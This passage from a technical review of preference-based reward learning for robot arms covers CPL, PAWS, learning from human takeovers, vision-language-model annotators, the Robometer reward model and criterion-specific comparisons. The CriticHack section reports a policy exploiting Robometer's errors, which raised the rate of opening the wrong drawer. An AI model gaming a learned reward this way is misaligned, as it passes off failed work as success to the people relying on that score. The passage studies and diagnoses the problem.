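Because the implied rewards have no fixed zero point, they can drift upwards without changing any forecast, and the Q values rise with them. A penalty on large implied rewards stops this. Without it, the score of a simulated Hopper fell from 74 to 10. On eight existing sets of human comparisons, the method matched or beat a separate reward model on six, and its results varied less from run to run. But the critic had to fit the answers while the policy was still changing, which sometimes made training unstable,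 and the method still needed a reinforcement learning stage.

### Writing the comparison in terms of the policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed that stage as well. Their method, CPL, assumes that people judge clips by regret. The regret of a single action is its advantage with the sign reversed, where

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

for the best possible policy. Leaving out the discount factor, the model of choice becomes

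P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(sum of A in clip 1 − sum of A in clip 2)

The next step comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the robot earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the best policy π chooses each action with probability exp(A(s, a)/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives

A(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

An action that the best policy takes often therefore has an advantage near zero, and one that it almost never takes has a very negative advantage. Substituting this into the model of choice leaves the policy as the only unknown:

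P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(α × sum of log π in clip 1 − α × sum of log π in clip 2)

The loss is −log P(chosen over rejected), as before, but minimising it now trains the policy itself.

Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two steps. In one clip, the arm hooks the microwave's handle and pulls, and the current policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. In the other, the arm hovers, and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks pulling is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91. The loss is 0.10 if the annotator picks pulling and 2.40 if the annotator picks hovering. In the second case, training shifts probability towards the hovering actions.

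This also rules out the constant per step that can make a robot loiter, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to one, so the program can't raise every advantage by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models, is the special case of CPL in which both clips are one step long and start from the same state.

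With limited answers, the loss doesn't determine how probable the policy should make actions that nobody has judged. Suppose a state offers three actions, and annotators have compared only the first two, splitting evenly. Policies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both fit the answers perfectly, but the second mostly takes the unjudged action. Hejna and colleagues break the tie by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the loss per answer is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions in the data.

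The CPL experiments used six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The clips came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a simulated annotator compared them by regret, as CPL assumes people do. With 10,000 comparisons and exact positions as input, CPL beat a learned reward followed by reinforcement learning in five of the six tasks. With camera images as input, the two methods performed about equally, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours and the other method took 16.5. CPL's lead grew when the annotator ranked 2,500 clips completely, but getting such a ranking from people would take about 25,000 answers, even with an efficient sorting procedure.

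The tests with real people used existing sets of 100 or 500 answers. That was too few for CPL alone, so Hejna and colleagues first trained another network to predict which of two whole clips the person would choose, and used its predictions as extra labels. This meant relying on a learned model of the person's judgments again. CPL scored higher than the learned reward on one Hopper dataset (109 to 89) but lower on one Walker dataset (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the Walker data followed a fixed set of rules that the regret model describes badly.

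### PAWS: scoring whole segments

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, June 2026) tested both methods again on ten Meta-World tasks, with far fewer answers. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all the data | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Learned score, then reinforcement learning | 48.9% | 70.7% |
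| The same, with a transformer reward model | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 51.6% | 78.2% |

Dropping the reward model made training simpler, but it did not help the methods learn more from each comparison. With 50 comparisons, CPL did worse than a method that ignored the comparisons, and even PAWS gained only about five percentage points.

PAWS keeps a learned score and changes how the policy uses it. The answers determine only each segment's total score, but a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score of each step. If the network divides a three-step total of 3 into 3, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 1, an algorithm that weights each step by the exponential of its score will copy the first action 20 times as strongly as each of the other two, even though the answers don't support that difference.

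PAWS avoids this by never using the score of a single step. It works as follows:

1. A network learns an advantage for each step, using the Bradley–Terry loss on segment totals.
2. Each segment receives a weight, exp(total advantage / λ). (This λ is unrelated to the one in CPL.)
3. The policy copies every action in the data, and each action counts as much as its segment's weight.

The programmer sets λ indirectly, by choosing how many segments should have a real influence on the policy:

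effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For three segments with totals of 2, 1 and 0, a λ of 10 gives an effective number of 2.98, so the policy copies all three almost equally. A λ of 0.5 gives 1.31, so it mostly copies the best. When the effective number is fixed, the arbitrary unit of the advantages doesn't affect the weights, because doubling every advantage also doubles λ. Adding a constant to every total multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

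The best evidence for this explanation comes from a test in which Taranovic and colleagues kept the learned advantage and changed only the weighting. With 500 comparisons, success averaged 78 per cent with segment weights and 67 per cent with step weights. In another test, the network learned from 64-step segments but the policy update used shorter ones. Success fell from 78.2 per cent at 64 steps to 69.9 at 16 and 64.3 at 8.

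However, the data suited the method. Each segment came from one of four policies of different skill, so its actions were mostly of similar quality. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions, as when a robot grasps an object neatly and then drops it. PAWS also did best on four simulated walking and running tasks with 500 comparisons, but the team hasn't tried it on a physical robot.

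Ten people who were not authors also gave 50 answers each for two of the arm tasks, and each run used one person's answers. PAWS opened a door 82 or 86 per cent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 77 per cent for the best alternative. It led by one or two percentage points at pressing a button, which was well within the margin of error.

### A takeover as a comparison

A person who takes the controls from a robot also expresses a preference, because they judge their own action better than what the robot was about to do. Imitation learning treats the correction as an example to copy. Treating it as a comparison assumes only that the person's action was better than the robot's, and it also uses the robot's mistake as training data.

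A fair comparison needs two actions from the same state, but nobody can restore a physical scene exactly to try the second. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore used unpaired labels in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. They marked the ten actions before each human takeover as undesirable and the person's actions as desirable, then trained the policy to make desirable actions more likely and undesirable ones less likely. These labels are crude, because some of the ten actions before a takeover may have been good.

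Later systems get their pairs by computing what the robot would have done if the human had not taken over. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, May 2026) records the action the policy proposed at each moment of a takeover. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) has the policy generate a new sequence of actions from the state where each stretch of human control began. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, November 2026) uses the robot's planned path and also builds pairs from the moments before the takeover.

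| | OHP-RL | PreferenceFlow | Temporal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | The person's action | The person's next ten actions | The corrected path; earlier moments before a takeover |
| Rejected | The action the policy proposed | Ten newly generated actions | The planned path; later moments before a takeover |
| What the pairs train | The policy, alongside a task reward | A score that steers a fixed policy | Value functions |
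| Physical robot | Franka arm, three tasks | Franka arm, four tasks | Recorded corrections of a Kinova arm |

OHP-RL adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning. If a is the policy's current action, the term is

β(s) × (distance from a to the person's action − distance from a to the rejected action)

and training makes it as small as possible. Suppose the rejected action is 0 and the person's is 1 on some scale. The bracket is 0 when a is 0.5 and −1 when a is 1, but it is also −1 when a is 3. Along this line, the term pushes the policy away from the mistake without penalising it for going further than the person did. The factor β(s), which a network learns, is larger in states where the critic rates the person's action above the policy's own, so the guidance fades as the robot improves.

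With OHP-RL, the robot succeeded 100 per cent of the time at pressing a bell from above, 70 per cent at pushing a ball and 68 per cent at moving a sandbag. The best of five other ways of using interventions reached 100, 46 and 66 per cent. Mo and colleagues then had the operator steer the robot only to safety, instead of towards the goal, in the sandbag task. Success fell from 68 to 52 per cent with OHP-RL, and from 66 to 30 per cent with a method that imitates the corrections. This is good evidence that a rough correction works better as a comparison than as an example. But the comparisons couldn't replace the task reward, which came from a network that recognised success in camera images. Without reinforcement learning on that reward, the robot succeeded at pressing the bell only 34 per cent of the time.

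PreferenceFlow needs no task reward and does not change the policy's weights. The policy is a flow-matching model, which turns random numbers into a sequence of actions in several small steps. A separate network, trained on the takeovers with the Bradley–Terry loss, scores these sequences. At each step, the program estimates the finished sequence and nudges it in the direction that raises its score.

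Tang and colleagues tested this on plugging in four kinds of connector, with 50 attempts at each. The fixed policy succeeded in 69 per cent of attempts and the guided one in 90.5 per cent. Training used 50 episodes per task, each with two to five seconds of human control, or roughly two to four minutes per task. Retraining the policy to imitate the same corrections gave 84.5 per cent. That is only 12 fewer successes in 200 attempts than PreferenceFlow, a difference that could be chance, so the corrections themselves probably account for most of the improvement.

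To guide the policy with the learned score, Tang and colleagues had to limit how steeply the score could change and train it to be nearly flat around actions from expert demonstrations. At the same strength of guidance, success fell to 15 per cent without the limit and to 5 per cent without the flattening. A simpler method, in which the policy generated five action sequences and the robot carried out the one with the highest score, worked just as well. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time and needed the score only to rank the five sequences.

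The human sequence wins every pair in such data, so a network can predict the labels by recognising how people move the controls. When Tang and colleagues let their network relate the ten actions to one another, success dropped to 77 per cent, and they suggest that the network may have learned to detect human style. The labels can also be wrong, because the newly generated sequence may be good even though the robot's earlier behaviour made the person step in. This is a particular risk late in a takeover, when the person has already moved the arm to a better position.

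Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised the Kinova arm as it moved objects. They treated each moment before a takeover as better than the next, assuming that people step in after watching things get worse. Value functions trained on these pairs predicted the time left before a takeover with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 seconds for those trained on pairs that compared the corrected path with the planned one moment by moment. The corrected-versus-planned pairs were better for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, although training for that test also used the true goals. Nobody has yet trained a robot on these value functions, so it isn't known whether they would improve its behaviour.

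### What is lost without a reward model

In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the same human comparisons with and without a reward model. Eight annotators compared possible paths drawn on a mobile robot's camera images, which gave more than 1.1 million comparisons. One version of the policy learned to copy the path that won most often in each scene. The other learned to produce paths that scored higher under a reward model trained on all the pairs, with a penalty for straying from the original policy. This training needed no trial and error, because the policy outputs a whole short path at once and the program can calculate how to change that path to raise its score.

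On recorded scenes, copying the winning paths reduced near-collisions by an average of 49.7 per cent across three policies, and training with the reward model reduced them by 53.1 per cent. On a physical four-legged robot, policies trained on the original recordings reached the goal in 9 of 45 attempts, those that copied the winning paths in 22, and those trained with the reward model in 25. The reward model may have a small advantage, but a difference of three successes is too small to establish it. Seneviratne and colleagues didn't test CPL, which learns from the rejected paths as well as the winning ones.

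The stronger argument for a reward model is that it can score attempts nobody has compared, including those of a later policy, so the robot can keep practising without new comparisons. CPL learns only from the actions in the compared clips. If the robot starts to behave differently, someone has to compare the new behaviour before CPL can learn from it. But a policy that keeps practising against a reward model has more opportunity to exploit the model's errors. Colaço Carr and colleagues also argue against using rewards because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when each person's preferences are consistent.

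At 30 actions per second, an unbroken two-second takeover gives PreferenceFlow 51 overlapping pairs, all from a situation where the robot needed help. But takeovers require more attention and skill than comparisons do. The operator has to watch the robot constantly, notice trouble in time and be able to guide a plug into a socket by remote control. The Mechanical Turk workers who helped the TurtleBot cross a living room needed only a web browser, and the robot kept moving while it waited for their answers.

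## 2024 to 2026: comparisons made by machines and general-purpose robot reward models

A reward model trained on human comparisons normally works for only one task. Robot-arm tasks have each needed thousands of answers, and at four seconds per answer, collecting even 2,500 for each of a hundred household tasks would take about 280 hours. Hejna and Sadigh's pretraining moves most of that work to older tasks but doesn't eliminate it. Since 2024, several groups have tried to label comparisons without people.

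### A vision-language model as the annotator

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, kept PEBBLE's training loop but had a vision-language model answer the questions. For each new task, a person writes one line, such as "to open the drawer". The rest is automatic:

1. The program picks two images at random from those the robot has produced so far.
2. The vision-language model describes both images and any difference in how well they achieve the goal.
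3. The program returns this description to the model and requests a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The program discards the −1 answers and trains the reward model on the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss.

In six of seven simulated tasks, all but folding a cloth, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons computed from the true reward. The machine's labels gave better results when the task was to sweep a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the true reward, as written, also gives points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

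They also had the model score single images from 0 to 1, which worked worse than comparisons in every task. In the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, so the reward network learned to output 0 everywhere. Comparisons seem to have the same advantage over scores when a machine makes them as when a person does.

The method needed many labels. Six of the tasks had budgets of 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons, and a person would take 17 to 28 hours to make 20,000 comparisons. The researchers also made the arm tasks easier to judge by rendering the robot transparent and placing the camera with a clear view of the object. A single image also can't show how fast or how hard the robot moved.

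### How often the labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true progress of each task. The model's labels were right more often than wrong in every task, and they were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. This pattern is fairly benign because errors do little harm when the two images show nearly equal progress.

Videos of physical robots are harder to compare. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, the final images of two attempts and a similar prompt. When the attempts differed in quality, it picked the better one 55.5 per cent of the time. When the attempts were at different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 65.1 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The prompt allowed the answer "no difference", so some misses may be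 abstentions. If all the misses were random errors, a program learning from the answers about quality would need about 80 times as many as it would from a perfect annotator.

### Lists instead of pairs

A machine doesn't get tired of looking at five images at once, so it could rank them all in one call. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested this in August 2026 with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They trained the reward on the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Luce's rule repeatedly: pick the best item, then the best of those that remain. With v = exp(score),

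P(A, then B, then C) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C)) × v(B) / (v(B) + v(C))

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49. With only two items, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The table shows average success rates over five runs on three Meta-World tasks. The oracle, included for reference, did not depend on the vision-language model's labels.

| Labels | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
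|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each, as in RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The results varied too much between runs to show which method was best. After correcting for the number of tests, Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between training on whole rankings and splitting them into pairs. It is a little surprising that rankings of four images had no obvious benefit over single pairs, because each ranking implies six pairs. Each run used 728 calls to the model (1,456 for the two-call version), so the runs with rankings of four received six times as many implied comparisons as the runs with single pairs.

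The choice of images may matter more. In a smaller test with one ranking of three images per round, the drawer policy succeeded 27 per cent of the time with randomly chosen images and 93 per cent with images from different stages of the task. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the difference makes sense because the prompt required a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle", and random images from the same task are often nearly identical.

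Other problems came from the labelling model. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions, and found that the models they tested performed poorly on grasping. Labels from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, led to no successful policies in a simple reaching task. Even when the labels work, each new task requires training a reward model from scratch, with hundreds or thousands of calls to the labelling model.

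### Robometer: one reward model for many tasks

The alternative is to train one reward model on so many tasks that it can score attempts at a new task without further labels. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues released such a model, Robometer, in March 2026. They trained it on 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, with some videos of people doing kitchen tasks.

Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters and some added outputs. In training, it receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos, and it predicts three things:

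- progress, from 0 to 1, at each frame of the first video;
- whether the task is complete at each of those frames;
- which of the two videos better carries out the instruction.

Robometer estimates progress at each frame using only that frame and earlier ones, so it can score an attempt from a single video while the robot is still moving.

For a successful demonstration, the progress label is the fraction of the video that has passed, so frame 4 of 8 gets 0.5. Operators often leave the camera running after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source and marked where the task usually ended. This took about two minutes per source. If the end point varied too much, they used the source only for comparisons.

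The comparisons come from three automatic sources:

- Different outcomes. Two attempts have the same instruction, but one succeeded and the other failed, or one got further. The better outcome wins.
- Wrong instruction. Two videos show different tasks, and the program picks the instruction of one of them. The matching video wins, and the other gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- Rewound video. The program takes a piece of a successful demonstration and plays some or all of it backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The forward version wins, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

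Comparisons don't determine the reward's unit or zero point. The progress labels supply both, because every successful demonstration runs from about 0 to 1 whatever the task. But labels based on elapsed time don't work for failures. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it at frame 6 of 8, elapsed time would give the drop a progress of 0.75, which is clearly wrong, and nobody has recorded the right number. A comparison only has to record that a successful attempt is better than this one, so a large amount of data from failed attempts becomes usable.

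Robometer processes the two videos together and compares them through an output separate from the progress score, so the comparisons can improve the progress estimates only by changing the network that both outputs share. The usual Bradley–Terry method would give each video a score and train on the difference. Liang and colleagues tried both and found that Robometer's approach worked better. They suggest that it helps to let the network relate the frames of one video directly to those of the other.

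### What the comparisons added

The researchers report that Robometer improves on earlier reward models by 14 per cent in rank correlation and 32 per cent in distinguishing successful from suboptimal attempts. These figures come from different tests. The 14 per cent roughly matches Robometer's average gain over the rival model RoboReward-4B in a test of whether predicted progress rises steadily through successful videos. In that test, Robometer's correlation with elapsed time was 0.92 on familiar kinds of data and 0.94 on new scenes, compared with 0.77 and 0.88 for RoboReward-4B.

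The second test used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the final scores put every pair of attempts in the right order and 0 if they get as many pairs wrong as right. The paper's text gives 0.66 for Robometer and 0.50 for RoboReward-4B, which is a gain of 32 per cent. Its tables give 0.64 for Robometer, which would be a gain of 28 per cent. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.64 means that about 82 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.50 means 75 per cent.

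Liang and colleagues also retrained the model without some of its ingredients and tested it on the new scenes:

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau | Score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels, no comparison loss | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full, minus wrong instructions | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
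| Full, minus rewound videos | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Without the comparison loss, the model tracked time in successful videos almost as well but was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones. This is the paper's best evidence for using comparisons. It also shows that correlation with time is a poor test of a reward, since the correlation barely changed. The most valuable pairs seem to be the ones with rewound videos, which contain no real failures.

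### Tasks behind the success rates

Liang and colleagues report that policies trained with Robometer had 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative. Each figure is an average over two tasks, with 20 test attempts per policy.

| Use of Robometer | Tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for practice on a physical arm | Moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table; putting corn in a pot and then the lid on | 2.5 times |
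| Reward for learning from a fixed set of good and bad attempts | Putting bread in an oven; putting a red bowl on a blue plate | 2.4 times |
| Choosing useful examples from unlabelled recordings | Stirring a pot; opening a red drawer | 4.5 times |

For the practice runs, a Franka arm started with π₀, a general-purpose policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time at each task. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the bowl and 70 per cent with the corn, compared with 55 and 20 per cent with RoboReward's. Robometer's success rates were about 1.5 and 3.5 times RoboReward's, an average of 2.5. The ratio of their average success rates, 77.5 and 37.5 per cent, is 2.1. The gain is large by either measure, but six tasks are few for a model meant to be general.

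The difference in the bowl task came mainly from failed attempts being scored as successes. RoboReward gave its top score to 6 successful attempts and 45 failed ones, often ones in which the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer identified 18 successes and did not score any failed attempt as a success. People still had to reset the scene between attempts.

### Models trained on absolute progress

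*RoboReward* (2026) describes the rival model, which learns to score each attempt from 1 to 5. Its training also required examples of failure, made by pairing videos of successful attempts with instructions that the robot had not followed. RoboReward learned to score finished attempts, so it was at some disadvantage in the practice runs, which used frame-by-frame rewards.

Much of Robometer's lead comes from its data. When Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's 45,000 trajectories, its tau was 0.55, only slightly above the 0.50 of the same-size RoboReward model. Training on the full dataset raised tau to 0.64. But a model trained only on progress could not have used many of the extra trajectories, because they were failures or recordings with unclear end points.

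Training on comparisons seems to improve the order of a model's scores more than their accuracy. On RoboReward's own benchmark of human-checked scores, the larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 on the five-point scale, and the version of Robometer trained on the same data had an average error of 0.75. In an outside test on simulated two-armed tasks, *RoboFailAtlas* found a larger progress error for Robometer than for RoboReward-4B (0.34 against 0.25). But Robometer scored a successful attempt above a failed one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for RoboReward-4B.

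Other systems learn a distance to the goal without any comparisons. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained such a distance as a value function alongside the policy. The program uses this function to label each action's advantage as positive or negative, and the policy receives the label as an extra input. According to *DistAL* (2026), which builds on the same design, the threshold between the two labels makes 30 per cent of them positive. At run time, the operator always sets the label to positive.

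### Testing a general-purpose reward

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, divides tests of robot reward models into three groups. Fidelity tests check whether the scores match real progress, rank attempts correctly and respond to the instruction. Robustness tests change the task, camera or robot, or include attempts that go wrong and recover. Usefulness tests measure whether the reward leads to better policies. A model that passes one group of tests may still fail another, partly because a policy can improve for reasons that have little to do with the reward, such as how it explores or when the scene is reset.

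Zhang and colleagues also object to labels based on elapsed time. Progress may jump when the robot completes a step and then stay level while it lines up the next one, but time-based labels keep rising, so a model trained on them learns to reward waiting.

A larger test from November 2026 supports this concern. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of physical robots. The best final scores were good enough to rank and filter whole attempts. But the frame-by-frame scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task, and no model indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment. *RoboValue* (2026), another benchmark, found that models can track forward progress well but be poor at detecting when the robot undoes it.

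The most worrying result comes from training a policy against Robometer. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points. With the simulator's true completion signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and the rate of opening the upper drawer hardly changed. On a physical Franka arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of attempts, against 10.0 per cent for those trained on the true signal.

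An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little. Successes outscored failures 85 per cent of the time overall, but only 54 per cent of the time against attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Training therefore replaced weak attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts, since both scored higher. Robometer's wrong-instruction pairs were meant to prevent such mistakes, and in its developers' own test it identified the matching video 97.6 per cent of the time. But that test involved telling different tasks apart, which is much easier than telling one drawer from another.

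Luo and colleagues eliminated the increase in wrong-object failures without using labels. They re-rendered each attempt with the objects not named in the instruction back in their original places, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. This worked in both simulated tasks they tried and on the physical arm.

### What the automatic labels leave out

The comparisons used to train Robometer concern whether the robot did the task and how much of it, and were made without anyone watching two videos and choosing between them. Some rest on human judgement, because in one data source people had scored how far each attempt got. The rest follow from recorded outcomes, mismatched instructions and reversed videos.

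Suppose one robot eases the microwave door open and another wrenches it open. Both succeed, so both videos end with a progress of 1. An outcome comparison needs one attempt to be more successful than the other, a wrong-instruction comparison needs two different tasks, and a rewound video is compared only with itself played forwards. None of these comparisons can therefore rank the gentle robot above the rough one. The progress labels don't distinguish a quick attempt from a slow one either, because progress runs from 0 to 1 over the length of each video. Robometer may still give higher scores to movements that resemble its demonstrations, but those scores would reflect the operators' habits rather than a preference anyone stated.

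Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues note that Robometer doesn't directly measure contact forces, grasp stability or safety-critical states. Earlier human comparisons missed some of this too, since a video doesn't show force, but human annotators can at least object to a movement that looks dangerous or uncomfortable. Zhang and colleagues say that people's labels can capture acceptable contact and unspoken preferences about behaviour, which elapsed time cannot. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment on a physical robot in which learned reward models scored unsafe behaviour too highly when human evaluators had rejected it.

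More capable labelling models have not closed the gap. *FLORA* (2026) presents a new reward model with an average error of 0.40, against 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for RoboReward. It also notes that public benchmarks don't test whether a model can detect when a robot acts poorly. In the paper's own test of this, GPT-6 Astra detected no failures, and the new model wrongly marked about 11 per cent of normal steps as failures.

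Robometer's comparison output could in principle learn from human answers as well as automatic ones, but the paper does not test this with people's preferences. It does show that adapting the model to a new set of failures takes about eight hours on a single graphics processor. Machine-made comparisons can show whether the robot finished the job across thousands of tasks, which would leave people to answer only the questions about how it should be done.

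## 2026: comparing attempts on named criteria

Questions about how a robot should do a job are often hard to answer with a single choice. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot moving toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it correctly uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator who cares most about hygiene will prefer the second attempt, and one who wants the toast on the plate will prefer the first, so their answers can cancel out when pooled.

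Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context" and prove what the Bradley–Terry model does with it. When every pair is equally likely to come up and the answers are unlimited, the learned scores rank each item by its average share of the votes against the others. This is a known voting rule, the Borda count, and it can give odd results. Suppose there are three attempts:

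- A places the toast neatly, but with the gripper.
- B uses the spatula and leaves the toast crooked on the plate.
- C uses the spatula and drops the toast back on the tray.

Sixty per cent of annotators care most about the result and rank the attempts A, B, C. The other 40 per cent care most about hygiene and rank them B, C, A.

| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average | Learned score |
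|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to either alternative. If C were not in the data, A would come first. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60 per cent who prefer A falsely reported that C was better than B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each item. The range is wide when annotators seem to use different standards. The alternative is to ask annotators about each standard separately.

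### Several answers about one pair

Torne and colleagues do this in Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), which they published in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. An annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and names the criteria that matter, such as speed or hygiene. For some tasks, the researchers supply the list.
2. The annotator picks a winner on each criterion. The annotator can also call the attempts equal, in which case the program drops that label.
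3. One reward model trains on all the labels. It is a vision-language model with four billion parameters, and it receives the camera images along with a question that names the criterion.
4. The program scores every stored attempt on a chosen set of criteria. It then standardises the scores for each criterion separately.
5. The policy learns to imitate the stored attempts with their scores written into its instruction, and at run time the operator writes in the scores to aim for.

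The reward model trains with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but its forecast now depends on the criterion k:

P(A over B on k) = logistic(r(A, k) − r(B, k))

Since k is a piece of text, the model can apply what it learned about "speed" to labels such as "fast" and "efficient".

Suppose a robot lays a table twice, once quickly but banging the plates down, and once slowly and gently. Annotators split evenly on which attempt is better overall, so an ordinary reward model learns to score them equally. But 95 per cent say the first was faster, a gap of 2.94 on speed, and 90 per cent say the second was more careful, a gap of 2.20 on care. After standardising, the first attempt might score 1.2 for speed and −0.9 for care, and the second −0.8 for speed and 1.3 for care. The policy can learn from both attempts, and the operator can then ask for 1.2 on both criteria, a combination that neither attempt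 achieved.

### Six tasks

The physical tests used a Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. In the cube task, the robot had to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator chose. The table lists only average success rates.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
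| Adding successful robot attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, which imitates demonstrations and successful attempts. The cube task favours FPL because its policy receives a separate score for each bowl rather than one overall score. The other methods placed the cube roughly at random. Without that task, FPL still leads by 33 points. The result for the shorts is the least certain, because the difference between 11 and 6 successes out of 20 could be due to chance.

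The fourth row shows that FPL's advantage doesn't come from having more labels. For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs on several criteria each, which produced 1,477 labels. The researchers then collected 1,492 overall comparisons for the rival method, but its policy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, compared with 14 for FPL's.

Each label on a named criterion also took a little over half as long to collect as an overall comparison, because the annotator watched the videos once and answered several questions. At that rate, a pair with five labels, as in the toast task, would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single overall answer.

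In the simulated tasks, FPL's advantage depended on whether the criteria conflicted. One task was to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. FPL succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the method using overall comparisons 79 per cent, a difference well within the error over three runs. However, FPL needed only 70 pairs, while the other method used 350. A third method, which averaged the scores from FPL's reward model and imitated higher-scoring attempts more strongly, succeeded only 18 per cent of the time. Most of the benefit in this task therefore seems to come from giving the policy scores as an input, which the method using overall comparisons also did.

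In the other simulated task, the robot had to quickly put a nut on the right-hand peg of two. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL's policy combined the two criteria and placed the nut on the right peg in 253 steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on the same number of overall comparisons. This is the clearest evidence that separate scores let a robot do something that its data doesn't include.

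Torne and colleagues also tested whether an operator could steer the same policies to the left peg without retraining. They describe FPL as the only method that did well on both pegs, but policies trained on overall comparisons also reached the left peg at least 96 per cent of the time, though more slowly. This was presumably possible because the operator could ask for a low overall score. The cube task is a better test of steering, because a single score from low to high cannot easily represent three bowls.

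### Separate questions for a language model

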